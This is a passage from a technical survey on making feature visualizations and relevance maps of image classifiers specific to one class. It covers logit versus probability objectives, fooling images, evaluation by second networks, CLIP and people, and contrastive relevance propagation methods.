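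The two reports on the log-probability disagree, probably because they used different image priors. Nguyen's good results came from a generator network with a learned prior, while most images in *Feature Visualization* rely on transformations and rescaled waves. When pixels can vary freely, many patterns can lower the scores of other classes, and few of them are recognisable. A generator cannot draw most of these patterns. *Feature Visualization* says that strong regularisation with a generative model fixes the problem whatever its cause, and that probabilities can then be a principled objective.

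A cleaner comparison would use the log-odds, whose gradient is $d$ without any shrinking factor. If images made from the log-odds looked worse than images made from logits under the same weak prior, vanishing gradients could not explain the difference.

### Selective images

An image of one class should be specific to that class as well as look good. Nguyen and colleagues argue that maximising one class's logit can also raise other logits, sometimes above the target's. In their example, an image that maximises the logit for the hartebeest is likely to raise the output for the impala too, because the two African antelopes look alike. The image may therefore not show what is unique about the hartebeest.

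They therefore argue for selective images, which excite the target's output more than any other output, and recommend maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm. They describe selective images as containing only features exclusive to the target. This seems too strong, because in the second step of the toy example, a feature that A shares with B raises the probability of A as long as C lacks it.

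Their second argument comes from probability theory. They treat image generation as drawing samples from the images that belong to class $c$, with the update

$$I \leftarrow I + \epsilon_1 \nabla_I \log p(c \mid I) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_I \log p(I) + \text{noise}$$

The first term moves the image towards one that the classifier assigns to $c$, the second moves it towards realistic images in general, and the noise adds variety. The log-probability is the correct objective in this scheme. The logit is not quite right, although Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well in practice.

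If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are equal, the first two terms of the formula add up to $\nabla_I \log p(I \mid c)$, the direction in which the image becomes more typical of its class. Subtracting the competing classes removes the features the antelopes share, and the prior restores them, along with everything else that realistic images have in common. The resulting image can show a whole hartebeest, but its legs and coat may come more from the prior than from the classifier.

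Srinivas and Fleuret's interpretation of the classifier, described in the previous section, may explain why logits do well under weak priors. It equates the logit gradient with the whole of $\nabla_I \log p(I \mid c)$ when all classes are equally common. To the extent that this holds for a trained network, maximizing the logit already includes a prior, while maximizing the log-probability requires a separate one. Adding a strong generator to the logit would then count the prior twice.

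*Feature Visualization* warns that a strong prior may make it unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues share the concern, although they found that their generator could also draw unrealistic images, including blurry and cut-up ones. They also trained a classifier on photos with swapped colour channels, and the generated images had the swapped colours, so the generator had not simply imposed the colours of normal photos. It is harder to check whether the generator adds details that the classifier ignores, such as an antelope's legs.

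### Saliency-driven class impressions

Another way to remove unwanted features is to change how fast each pixel's value changes. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) wanted to suppress weak features such as background, which may belong to several classes, and to show one object per image. In their images for "Madagascar cat", ordinary ascent had produced two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. The optimiser had raised the logit both by making the features in a few pixels clearer and by spreading the same features to more pixels.

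Their method starts from an average image plus random noise and climbs the logit with a total-variation penalty. It then proceeds in two passes.

1. In the first pass, which lasts 500 steps, each pixel gets its own step size. The program keeps a running total of the gradients so far, with each new gradient scaled to the same length, and turns the total into a map of step sizes. Pixels that have contributed most to the logit change fastest.
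2. The program finds the circular region in which these step sizes add up to the largest total.
3. In the second pass, it develops that region again. At first only pixels within a radius of 1 around its centre can change, and the radius grows steadily to 150 over 150 steps. One object grows outwards from the centre, while the total-variation penalty fades its surroundings.

Addepalli and colleagues show images with a single, smoother object where the older method had produced several. They also used the method to blend classes deliberately, developing one class around a starting pixel for a few steps and then a second class from another region. One such image fuses a fish and a hen. The classifier does not confidently assign these blended images to either class. They suggest using them to train classifiers that are more robust or that can decline to answer.

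The evidence for better images is visual, and the method doesn't compare the target with its rivals, since the objective and the step sizes both come from the target's logit alone. Faster steps for salient pixels may suppress background, which often has a small gradient, but fur has a large gradient for every breed of dog. In the toy classifier, multiplying each entry of the raw gradient by its own size changes the direction from (2, 3, 0) to (4, 9, 0). One step of length 1 then gives A a probability of 0.68, compared with 0.74 for the raw gradient, because even more of the step goes into the shared input. This is a simplified version of the rule, but it shows that a salient input is not always specific to the class.

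### When strong features hide weak ones

Maximising a class's logit can also hide features that belong to that class. This was a practical problem in a contest that Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The organisers used an ImageNet classifier with implanted trojans, which are hidden rules that cause a wrong prediction when a particular trigger appears. For example, a carrot in a photo could make the classifier label it "drum". One task was to discover four secret triggers.

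Tagade and Rumbelow entered a method called Prototype Generation. It adjusts pixels directly under weak priors, mainly random transformations and a light penalty on fine-grained noise, so that the images show what the network learned rather than what an image generator can produce. It also rewards differences between images of the same class. Their earlier version maximised the logit, but they found that this tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind the class's stronger ones. For example, an image for "drum" would be filled with drums and would not show the carrot that triggers the trojan.

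Tagade and Rumbelow therefore switched to cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. Using it, they identified three of the four secret triggers (spoon, carrot and chair) but guessed a Christmas tree for the fourth, a potted plant. Two other entries identified all four. Tagade and Rumbelow say that strong features still tended to crowd out the trojans. The contest did not score a logit version of their method, so it is unclear how much the new objective helped.

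Their description does not specify which two vectors they compared, and the choice affects specificity. In the toy classifier, the cosine between the input and A's weights is highest when the input points in the direction (2, 3, 0), the same direction as for the raw logit, so the shared input stays. The cosine between the list of logits and the list (1, 0, 0) is highest when B and C both have a logit of zero, which leaves only $x_1$. This second cosine removes what A shares with competing classes and does not reward pushing their logits below zero.

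Casper and colleagues describe two other entries that penalised resemblance to the target class itself rather than to competing classes. If the target class is drums, a generated trigger that looks like a drum probably shows the ordinary features of drums, not the trojan. Removing those features helps when looking for a trojan, but someone comparing two breeds of dog would want to remove the features of the other breed.

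### Recent objectives and explicit subtraction

Recent methods for generating class images mostly maximize the raw class score, or logit. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) did this over 1,000 steps, applying random transformations and adjusting the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. They used the same method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Images from MobileNet, the smallest convolutional network, tended to repeat the object, with several ladybirds or butterflies in one image, while the transformer's images were more diffuse.

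Zhu and Cangelosi justify maximising the logit with the same argument as Simonyan and colleagues. But a class can have a high logit without having a high probability, which is the hartebeest problem. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also maximises a raw activation, with a total-variation penalty.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) generates images for concepts such as "car" or "cat" by maximising the normalised objective $f(I) \cdot v / \lVert f(I) \rVert$, where $f(I)$ is a layer's activations for image $I$ and $v$ is the direction that represents the concept. Because the objective divides by the length of the activations, scaling them all up does not increase it. But if the directions for two breeds of dog both include fur, adding fur to the image still increases the objective for either breed.

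Generators can also suppress competing classes without explicitly subtracting them, because the gradient of a softmax cross-entropy loss already includes those classes. *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (Karagounis, 2024) trains a generator that takes a class number and produces an image for it. A fixed classifier labels the image, and training minimises the cross-entropy between that prediction and the requested class.

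Explicit subtraction seems to be rare in work on explaining classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in passing that one could study how a network distinguishes impalas from hartebeests by generating an image that maximises the impala output and minimises the hartebeest output. The images they show for pairs of classes instead activate both outputs at once. Combining "castle" with "candle", for example, produces what looks like a castle on fire.

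The clearest examples come from privacy research on model inversion, which tests how much of a classifier's private training data someone could reconstruct from it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, minimised

$$-y_c + \max_{j \neq c} y_j$$

which is the negative of the margin. Their stated reason was that the vanishing gradient of the cross-entropy slows the search or stops it early. The margin's gradient with respect to the logits remains 1 for the target and −1 for the strongest rival.

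*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) subtracts the several highest-scoring rivals instead of only the strongest, to make the reconstruction more discriminative. In the toy classifier, where B and C alternated as the strongest rival, subtracting both at once would avoid the sudden changes of direction.

Researchers in this field have not agreed on whether to subtract competing classes either. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues for maximising the logit instead of the log-probability. *MIBench* (2024) compared several objectives on a face classifier and found that the best one depended on the setup. Maximising the logit worked best only when the search also used additional networks trained to imitate the classifier.

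## Testing whether a generated image is classified as one class only

Feeding a generated image back to the network and reading off the predicted class does not show that the image belongs to the target class alone, whichever objective produced it. The network can rank the target first while also giving a rival class a very high score, and it can classify an image with near certainty even when people recognize nothing in it.

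### Four criteria

An image passes the weakest test if the target class has the highest logit. Maximising the target logit does not guarantee even this, as Nguyen and colleagues argued with the example of the hartebeest and the impala. A stricter test sets a minimum probability for the target, such as 0.99, or a minimum margin over the strongest competing class. The third test compares each competing class's logit on the generated image with the same class's logits on real photos.

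Probability and margin measure nearly the same thing. With $K$ classes and a margin of $m$,

$$m - \log(K-1) \;\le\; \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} \;\le\; m$$

The margin approximately equals the log-odds when one competing class scores far above the others, and exceeds them by $\log(K-1)$ when all $K-1$ competing classes tie. A probability above 0.99 therefore guarantees a margin above about 4.6, but a network with 1,000 classes needs a margin of about 11.5 to guarantee a probability of 0.99.

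Neither criterion limits how high a competing class's logit can be. Suppose an image has a logit of 30 for bullmastiff and 20 for boxer, and all other logits are far lower. The bullmastiff probability is $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.99995. Logits of 12 and 2 would give the same probability. But 20 may be a very high score for boxer, perhaps higher than most boxer photos get. If so, the image contains many boxer features that the probability does not reflect.

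Whether 20 is high depends on the other logits of the same image. Because of shift invariance, logits have to be centred before anyone compares them across images, which means subtracting the average over all classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = y_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j y_j$$

Two generated images might both have logits of 30 for bullmastiff and 20 for boxer, and a target probability of 0.99995. If the average logit over all 1,000 classes is 4 for the first image and 10 for the second, subtracting it gives centred boxer logits of 16 and 10. If the centred boxer logit is typically 15 for boxer photos and 11 for bullmastiff photos, the first image contains more evidence for a boxer than a typical boxer photo, while the second contains less than a typical bullmastiff photo.

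Centring the logits by subtracting their average works less well with few classes, because the target's own logit then has a larger effect on the average. In a network with three classes, raising the target logit by 30 raises the average by 10, so both rivals' centred logits fall by 10 even if their raw logits haven't changed. With few classes, it is safer to subtract the average of the classes other than the target and the rival being measured.

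The comparison also needs photos of both the rival class and the target class. If the target is a bullmastiff and the rival is a boxer, boxer photos show how high the boxer logit goes when a boxer is present. Bullmastiff photos show how high it normally goes without a boxer, which may still be quite high because a bullmastiff's fur and ears also raise it. A generated image whose boxer logit matches that of bullmastiff photos is about as specific as a photo. If its boxer logit is far lower, either the image leaves out the shared features or the optimiser has found a pattern that suppresses the boxer logit, and the logit alone is not enough to tell which.

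Generated images can also push logits beyond the range seen on photos, as happened in the gradient-free search on CaffeNet. The logits of rival classes may then be out of range too, because everything in the image is exaggerated. One remedy is to save the image at the step where the target's centred logit reaches its median on photos of the target, and to measure the rival logits on that image.

### High success rates and poor shapes

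A direct comparison of objectives comes from 3D shapes rather than photos. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, explained a classifier that sorts point clouds, which represent an object by points on its surface, into 40 classes such as airplane, stool and vase. It labels 89.2% of real test shapes correctly. Tan's image prior, or rather shape prior, was a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of 250 steps. At every step Tan also moved the points along the gradient of the objective. The comparison covered the logit, the softmax probability and the log-probability:

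| Objective | Success rate | Modified Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Chamfer distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 | 0.045 |

The success rate is the share of shapes that the classifier assigns to the intended class, so it applies only the weakest of the four criteria. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a network's features for generated and real shapes. The Chamfer distance is the average distance from a point of the generated shape to the nearest point of a real one. Tan combines the last three columns into one score, which is 4.01 for the logit, 4.83 for the probability and 5.68 for the log-probability. The shapes from the logit had more stray points, and those from the probability were malformed.

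Tan concludes that the log-probability is the best choice, and takes the Modified Inception Score as a sign that its shapes are more representative and more diverse. That reading is doubtful. The score is

$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_j)\big)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the classifier's predictions for two shapes differ. If all the shapes for "vase" got the prediction "vase" with certainty, the score within that class would be 1, the lowest possible value. The low scores of the two successful objectives suggest that Tan did average within classes. In that case the log-probability gained from its failures, since 38.5% of its shapes landed in some other class and made the predictions more varied.

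The two distances are better evidence that the log-probability gives more realistic shapes, although its FID is only slightly better than the probability's. But the realism may not come from the classifier. Tan's generator receives the class label as an input, so it can produce something like an airplane even if the classifier's gradient has little effect. With another generator that Tan tried, adding the label raised success from 3.8% to 70.2%.

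Success and realism may also trade off whatever the objective. Tan tried several arrangements of the inputs to the generator's attention layers. One had a success rate of 6.25% and an FID of 0.009, and another had 95% and 0.038. The objectives in the three-way comparison may therefore have differed mainly in how strongly they made the classifier steer the generator. It is unclear whether Tan adjusted this strength separately for each objective. A fairer comparison would adjust it until all three reached the same success rate, and then compare the shapes.

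### Fooling images

Another weakness of Tan's success rate is that the same classifier guided the generation and evaluated the result. An optimiser that searches for inputs a network assigns to a class will usually find some, so the network's classification of those inputs shows mainly that the search worked.

In the classic demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mostly used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. The search keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one of these images at random and alters it. If the network gives the altered image a higher probability for any class than it gives that class's current best image, the altered image replaces the current best. They ran the search on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

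For the digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. For ImageNet, the result depended on how the search represented an image. When it changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99% and looked like television static. When the images were drawn by small pattern-generating networks, which favour symmetry and repetition, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the confidence for natural images, and many images exceeded 99.99%. People who did not already know the class would not have recognised it from the image.

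All of these images pass a threshold on the target class's softmax probability, so by the usual numerical standard they are images of one class only. A probability above 0.5 also means that the target class ranks first. At least for ImageNet, the classification doesn't depend on one exact alignment with the pixel grid, because the confidence was averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

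The patterned images do contain features of their target classes. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" image has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class, not everything typical of it. In this respect, a fooling image is an extreme case of what methods that subtract competing classes aim for. It may contain little besides discriminative features and still be useless as a picture, because a viewer learns little from seeing stitching without a ball.

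The network was hardest to fool on ImageNet's dog and cat classes. One possible reason is that ImageNet has so many dogs and cats that the network had seen more training photos of them. The other is that, because of the softmax, an image for "Japanese spaniel" has to score high for that breed and low for the Blenheim spaniel, and the search had difficulty finding one. The same run also tended to produce similar images for related classes, such as three kinds of small, fluffy dog. If the second explanation is right, a probability threshold helps exclude images that also score high for a similar class. But it still only tests whether one breed outscores the other, not whether a person could tell which breed the image shows.

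### Checks by a second network

Agreement from a network with different weights is stronger evidence because that network wasn't used to optimise the image. It isn't conclusive, since networks trained on the same photos can make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images on one network and tested them on another that differed either in its random starting weights or in its architecture. Some images got at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others worked only on the first.

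A check by a second network may also be too lenient about the class. *SpiderNets* (2025) generated 500 images from a network that predicts how much fear a picture will evoke, and gave them to an ImageNet classifier that had not been adapted to this task. For 83.8% of the images, the top class was one of seven related to spiders. This is good evidence that the images show spiders, although both networks were ResNets. But the classifier labelled every one of those images "tarantula", so none would have passed if the aim had been a picture of a wolf spider or a barn spider.

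Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, devised a more demanding test, in which a second classifier learns from the generated images alone and then has to classify real ones. Their motive was practical. They wanted to train small classifiers to detect sleep apnea without sharing patients' recordings. They worked out the method on handwritten digits:

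1. Train a first network on real digits.
2. Take a small generator that turns random noise into an image, and move its output by rewarding or penalising a random set of classes for a while. This step adds variety.
3. Adjust the generator to maximise the target logit, and stop when the target's output exceeds both every other output and a threshold of 0.99.
4. Repeat until there are 60,000 images, train a second classifier on them and test it on real digits.

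A second network with the same architecture, trained on generated images, classified 95.51% of the real digits correctly, compared with 99.30% when trained on real data. A larger network with different internal functions reached 94.53%. Other kinds of classifier scored much lower, with 48.91% for a network without convolutional layers, 39.71% for a support vector machine and 23.20% for a random forest, compared with about 10% for guessing. These three classifiers each scored more than 92% when trained on real digits.

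This test has an advantage over reading off a prediction because, to classify real digits, the second classifier must learn from the images what separates each class from the other nine. Images full of shared features would not be enough. However, the large gap between kinds of classifier suggests that much of what the images contain is usable only by networks similar to the first. Nikolaidis and colleagues also pushed the images away from real digits, as measured by the activations of a late layer, and the second network still reached 94.33%, which suggests the same thing.

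They also generated 100 images from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks. That network gave every image a probability of at least 99% for the intended class. Three other networks, trained on the real photos, classified 89%, 75% and 69% of the images as the intended class, with the highest figure coming from the network that had the same architecture as the first. Five people, who had classified between 84% and 93% of real photos correctly, chose the intended class for between 16% and 40% of the generated images. For 81 of the 100 images, most of the five disagreed with the network. The exact figures are uncertain with so few images and people, but the gap between the networks and the people is too wide to be due to chance. Testing images on other convolutional networks therefore can't replace showing them to people.

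### Checks by a vision-language model

A vision-language model differs more from the classifier under study because it learned from images and their captions rather than from a fixed list of classes. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared several methods using CLIP, a popular model of this kind. They put each ImageNet class name into 80 templates such as "a photo of a {label}" and averaged the resulting text vectors. They then compared each generated image with the averages for all classes and counted how often the correct class was the closest match.

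Their own method doesn't maximise a class score. It takes 50 training photos of the target class, records how the activations in each channel of several layers are distributed, and adjusts a random image until its activations have a similar distribution. An image with ten bell peppers would have too many high activations, so the match discourages repetition. The main comparison methods were these:

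- Fourier, the recipe from *Feature Visualization* that adjusts the waves making up the image.
- MACO, which fixes the strengths of the waves at those of typical photos and adjusts only their positions.
- DeepInversion, which combines the class objective with matching of simpler activation statistics.
- Plug-In Inversion, which relies heavily on random changes to the image during optimisation.

Görgün and colleagues generated three images for each class with every method. The table gives the percentage of images that got the right class, first from the network that produced them and then from CLIP:

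| Network | Images | Same network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fourier | 21.30 | 6.73 |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| ResNet-50 | Real photos | – | 69.11 |
| ConvNeXt | Fourier | 60.07 | 2.77 |
| ConvNeXt | MACO | 66.07 | 7.20 |
| ConvNeXt | Plug-In Inversion | 100.00 | 1.97 |
| ConvNeXt | VITAL | 99.97 | 63.53 |
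| ConvNeXt | Real photos | – | 65.66 |

Testing generated images on the same network used to make them can be uninformative. When Plug-In Inversion was used on ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, ConvNeXt put every image in the right class, but CLIP, a different model, did so for only about one in fifty. ConvNeXt classified VITAL's images with almost the same accuracy, and CLIP recognised nearly as many of them as of real photos.

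The low figures for Fourier and MACO in the first column are surprising because both methods maximise the target logit. Görgün and colleagues attribute them to irrelevant features that mislead the network. Another cause may be that both methods optimised random crops, on average about a quarter of the image in size, while the network had to classify the whole image. With larger images, 1,024 pixels a side, the figures for ResNet-50 fell to 3.43% for Fourier and 2.10% for MACO. Without this check, someone who maximises a logit may not notice that the network assigns the image to another class.

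Having CLIP choose among 1,000 class names tests an image's specificity only roughly, because CLIP also confuses similar classes in real photos. In the ResNet-50 comparison, CLIP ranked the right name first for 69.11% of real photos and among the top five for 92.23%. The figures for VITAL's images were 66.62% and 92.56%, so these images do not appear to be more ambiguous to CLIP than photos are. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised a larger share of VITAL's images (68.17%) than of real photos (64.78%), probably because the images are more typical of their class than the average photo rather than more realistic.

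Görgün and colleagues also list the two highest probabilities that ResNet-50 gave for two example classes. Real tiger images had 0.8625 for tiger and 0.1363 for tiger cat. VITAL's had 0.8609 and 0.1382, and DeepInversion's had 0.9984 and 0.0013. Since the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits, the tiger logit exceeded the tiger cat logit by about 1.8 for the photos and for VITAL, and by about 6.6 for DeepInversion. DeepInversion's image is by far the most specific by this measure, but it is too specific compared with the photos. CLIP also recognizes DeepInversion's images poorly, which suggests that a large margin does not indicate a good picture. For the Maltese dog, the top two classes for MACO's image were both wrong, with 0.4127 for silky terrier and 0.2002 for coral reef.

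VITAL scores well, but its images are a less reliable guide to what the classifier uses. The method copies activation statistics from photos of the class, so anything these photos have in common can appear in the image, including fur that all dogs share. Görgün and colleagues tried weighting the activations by their relevance to the class, using the relevance propagation that Bach and colleagues introduced. The image for the mushroom "agaric" then kept only the cap and its colours. They describe a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. CLIP scores favour images that people understand, but they can't measure faithfulness because CLIP has no access to the network's reasoning.

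### Checks by people

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well an image fits a given class name. VITAL's images scored much higher than those of the other methods, but the researchers acknowledge that participants who see the class name know what to look for. They therefore also asked for free descriptions of the images and measured how close each description was in meaning to the class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

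Asking people to describe an image in their own words is a good test of whether they can recognise the object, but a weak test of specificity. Someone who sees a bullmastiff image and writes "big brown dog" would score well without having noticed anything that distinguishes the breed. A test of specificity should have people choose between the target class and its closest competing classes, without knowing which one the image is supposed to show.

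Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, came closer to this. They generated images by maximising the raw logits of a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists then assigned each real and each generated image to one class or marked it as uncertain. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.75 on the real images and 0.31 on the generated ones.

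Kappa measures whether the pathologists agree with one another, so a misleading image that fooled all four in the same way would raise it. The comparison with real scans is still useful, because if experts cannot tell two classes apart in real images, their failure with generated ones is little evidence about the method. For cancer subtypes, agreement was already lower on the real scans, and the generated images for overlapping subtypes, such as colon and rectal cancer, were hard to separate. Gustav and colleagues also tried to replace the pathologists with automatic measures of visual similarity, but these matched the pathologists' judgements only to a limited extent.

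### A network altered to show a chosen image

All these tests assume that no one has tampered with the network. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that someone can train a network further so that it produces a generated image they have chosen, with little effect on how it classifies photos. They altered a ResNet-50 so that the image for "wolf spider" had the eyes and coat of a Dalmatian and the green of a tennis ball. Accuracy on photos fell only from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the wolf spider output separated wolf spiders from other classes as well as before.

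This is possible because gradient ascent starts from noise and passes through images unlike any photo, and accuracy on photos does little to limit how the network responds to such images. In a second demonstration, a weapons classifier had learned from deliberately wrong labels to treat assault rifles as harmless. After the alteration, the image generated for its assault rifle feature showed a penguin, so an inspector who relied on generated images would have missed the fault.

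An outside check with CLIP would show that something is wrong. After the change to the ResNet-50, CLIP's similarity score between the generated image and a description of the real class fell from 0.29 to 0.23, while the score for a description of the chosen picture rose from 0.23 to 0.31. But an ordinary failed optimisation could also cause such a mismatch. Bareeva and colleagues recommend looking at the real photos that activate the output most. The top photo for the wolf spider output was a Dalmatian, but the others were still largely spiders. No assault rifle feature turned into a penguin feature either, since the 100 most activating photos contained no penguins. This check needs a suitable collection of photos, which an outside inspector may not have.

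### A combined protocol

Each of these tests covers a gap left by another, so a protocol for unique classification should combine them. The following order puts the cheap tests first:

1. **Choose the rivals in advance.** Take the classes that the network most often confuses with the target on real photos. Record the centred logits of the target and these rivals on held-out photos of each class.
2. **Generate several images from different random starts**, under a fixed stopping rule, and count the failures. Make a second set with the plain target logit, using the same prior and the same number of steps. Without it, nobody can tell whether subtracting rivals helped.
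3. **Classify the whole images with the original network.** Require the target to come first, and report the log-odds and the margin rather than only a probability that rounds to 1. Repeat this with small shifts and rescalings.
4. **Compare the rivals' centred logits with the recorded values**, at a step where the target's logit is within its normal range. A rival logit at the level of the rival's own photos is a failure even if the target probability is 0.99995. A value far below the level of the target's photos calls for a closer look at steps 5 and 6.
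5. **Give the images to other models.** These should include a different architecture and a vision-language model, and they should choose among individual breeds rather than accept any dog. Their accuracy on real photos of the same classes is the standard of comparison.
6. **Ask people to choose between the target and its closest rivals**, with an option for "neither". Mix in real photos, and do not reveal the intended class.
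7. **Look at the real photos that activate the target output most.** If they show something other than the generated image does, suspect the optimisation or the network before drawing any conclusion about the class.

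## Subtracting rival classes in relevance propagation

Relevance maps of a given photo can fail to be specific in a more basic way than generated images, because maps for different classes can be almost identical. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* shows this for zebra and elephant. Gu, Yang and Tresp also tested ordinary ImageNet photos on three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet). They made four maps per photo, one for each of the three most probable classes and one for ten classes picked at random from the top 100, and the four maps were almost identical.

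### Why the starting class hardly matters

In relevance propagation, the choice of class affects only where the process starts. Gu and colleagues used a common variant, the $z^+$-rule, which ignores negative weights:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}\, R_k$$

Here $w_{ik}^+$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fractions depend on the network's weights and its activations for this photo, but not on the class the map is meant to explain. Each layer therefore mixes the relevance from above in fixed proportions. Because none of these proportions is negative, the mixing tends to shrink the difference between two starting points.

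Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. The first class starts with all its relevance on the left unit, and the second with all its relevance on the right. One layer down, the left unit holds 60% of the relevance for the first class and 40% for the second. After three layers, it holds 50.4% and 49.6%, and the two maps look the same.

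Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version of this. Passing relevance through a layer means multiplying it by a matrix, and a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. Such a matrix turns every starting vector $v$ into a multiple of the same vector $c$:

$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

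Rescaling the map for display removes the multiple, so the class can affect at most the sign. The proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no all-zero column and no two orthogonal columns. It also concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this result. They made VGG-16 maps of one photo for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", scaled both to the range from 0 to 1, and found that the absolute differences added up to 0.000371. On 200 ImageNet photos, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

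The basic propagation rule, which keeps negative weights, does not converge, because in ReLU networks it amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input. But its maps are noisy, which is a reason to prefer the $z^+$-rule.

Gu and colleagues argued instead that the pattern of active and inactive units determines the map, because a unit that is inactive on the photo or loses out in a pooling layer receives no relevance, whatever the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their measurements support their view, since an ordinary gradient passes through the same pattern and still changes with the class.

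In a later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that the $z^+$-rule and similar rules add up the weights of active units, and that this sum points roughly towards the input image. They therefore expect randomising the upper layers to change the maps little, but deleting most of those layers' weights to change them a lot. On VGG16, the deletions did remove much of the maps' content. Zheng and colleagues count this as evidence against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which they take to mean that no change to the top layers can affect the maps. That reading seems too strong, because deleting weights fills the matrices with zeros, which reduces the mixing and may violate the conditions of Sixt and colleagues' proof. Under both theories, the choice of output normally has little influence on the map.

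### Three opposing signals

Three methods keep the $z^+$-rule but send down an opposing signal as well, to cancel what the classes have in common.

The earliest method is contrastive excitation backpropagation, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They define a unit's relevance as the probability that a random walk reaches it. The walk starts at the chosen output and goes down one layer at a time, and the fractions in the formula above are the probabilities of each move. The contrastive version has four steps.

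1. Put a relevance of 1 on the target output, for example elephant, and pass it down one layer.
2. Make a virtual "non-elephant" output by flipping the sign of every weight that leads into the elephant output. Put a relevance of 1 on it and pass that down one layer too.
3. Subtract the non-elephant result from the elephant result.
4. Propagate the difference to a chosen layer in the middle of the network, add up the channels, and set negative cells to zero.

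This calculation involves no other class. The non-elephant output represents whatever lowers the elephant logit, so the method removes a zebra from the heatmap only if training has given zebra features negative weights for elephant. Flipping the signs works because the $z^+$-rule discards negative weights, and the flipped output restores them. Class activation maps already use the negative weights, so the flipped map is the original with its sign reversed, and subtracting it doesn't move the brightest point.

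Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP), by Gu and colleagues, makes a complete map for the target class and a complete opposing map, then subtracts the second from the first at the pixels. The target map starts with the logit $y_c$ at the target output. The opposing map starts with the same amount, which CLRP1 spreads evenly over all the other classes and CLRP2 puts on a sign-flipped copy of the target output. Both versions then set negative pixels to zero.

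For a given photo, propagation is linear, so subtracting two finished maps gives the same result as subtracting near the top of the network and propagating the difference. CLRP2, before the negative values are removed, is therefore contrastive excitation backpropagation multiplied by $y_c$ and continued down to the pixels. CLRP2 can also explain a hidden unit, which has no rival classes. Gu and colleagues used it on a photo that VGG16 labelled "toyshop" to show that different units responded to a lion, a gorilla and a monkey. Plain relevance maps for these units looked alike.

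The linearity also allows CLRP1 to run as a single pass that starts with $y_c$ at the target and $-y_c/(K-1)$ at each of the $K-1$ rivals. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe it this way and object to the equal penalties. If a photo shows a spider on its web, CLRP1 penalises "teapot" as much as it penalises the spider. Their own method, Softmax-Gradient LRP, starts from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

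$$R_c = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad R_j = -p_c\, p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

A single pass propagates these signed values to the pixels, where negative relevance is again set to zero. Each rival's softmax weight relative to the target's value is $p_j/(1-p_c)$, so the method mainly subtracts rivals to which the network assigns high probability.

### One photo through all three

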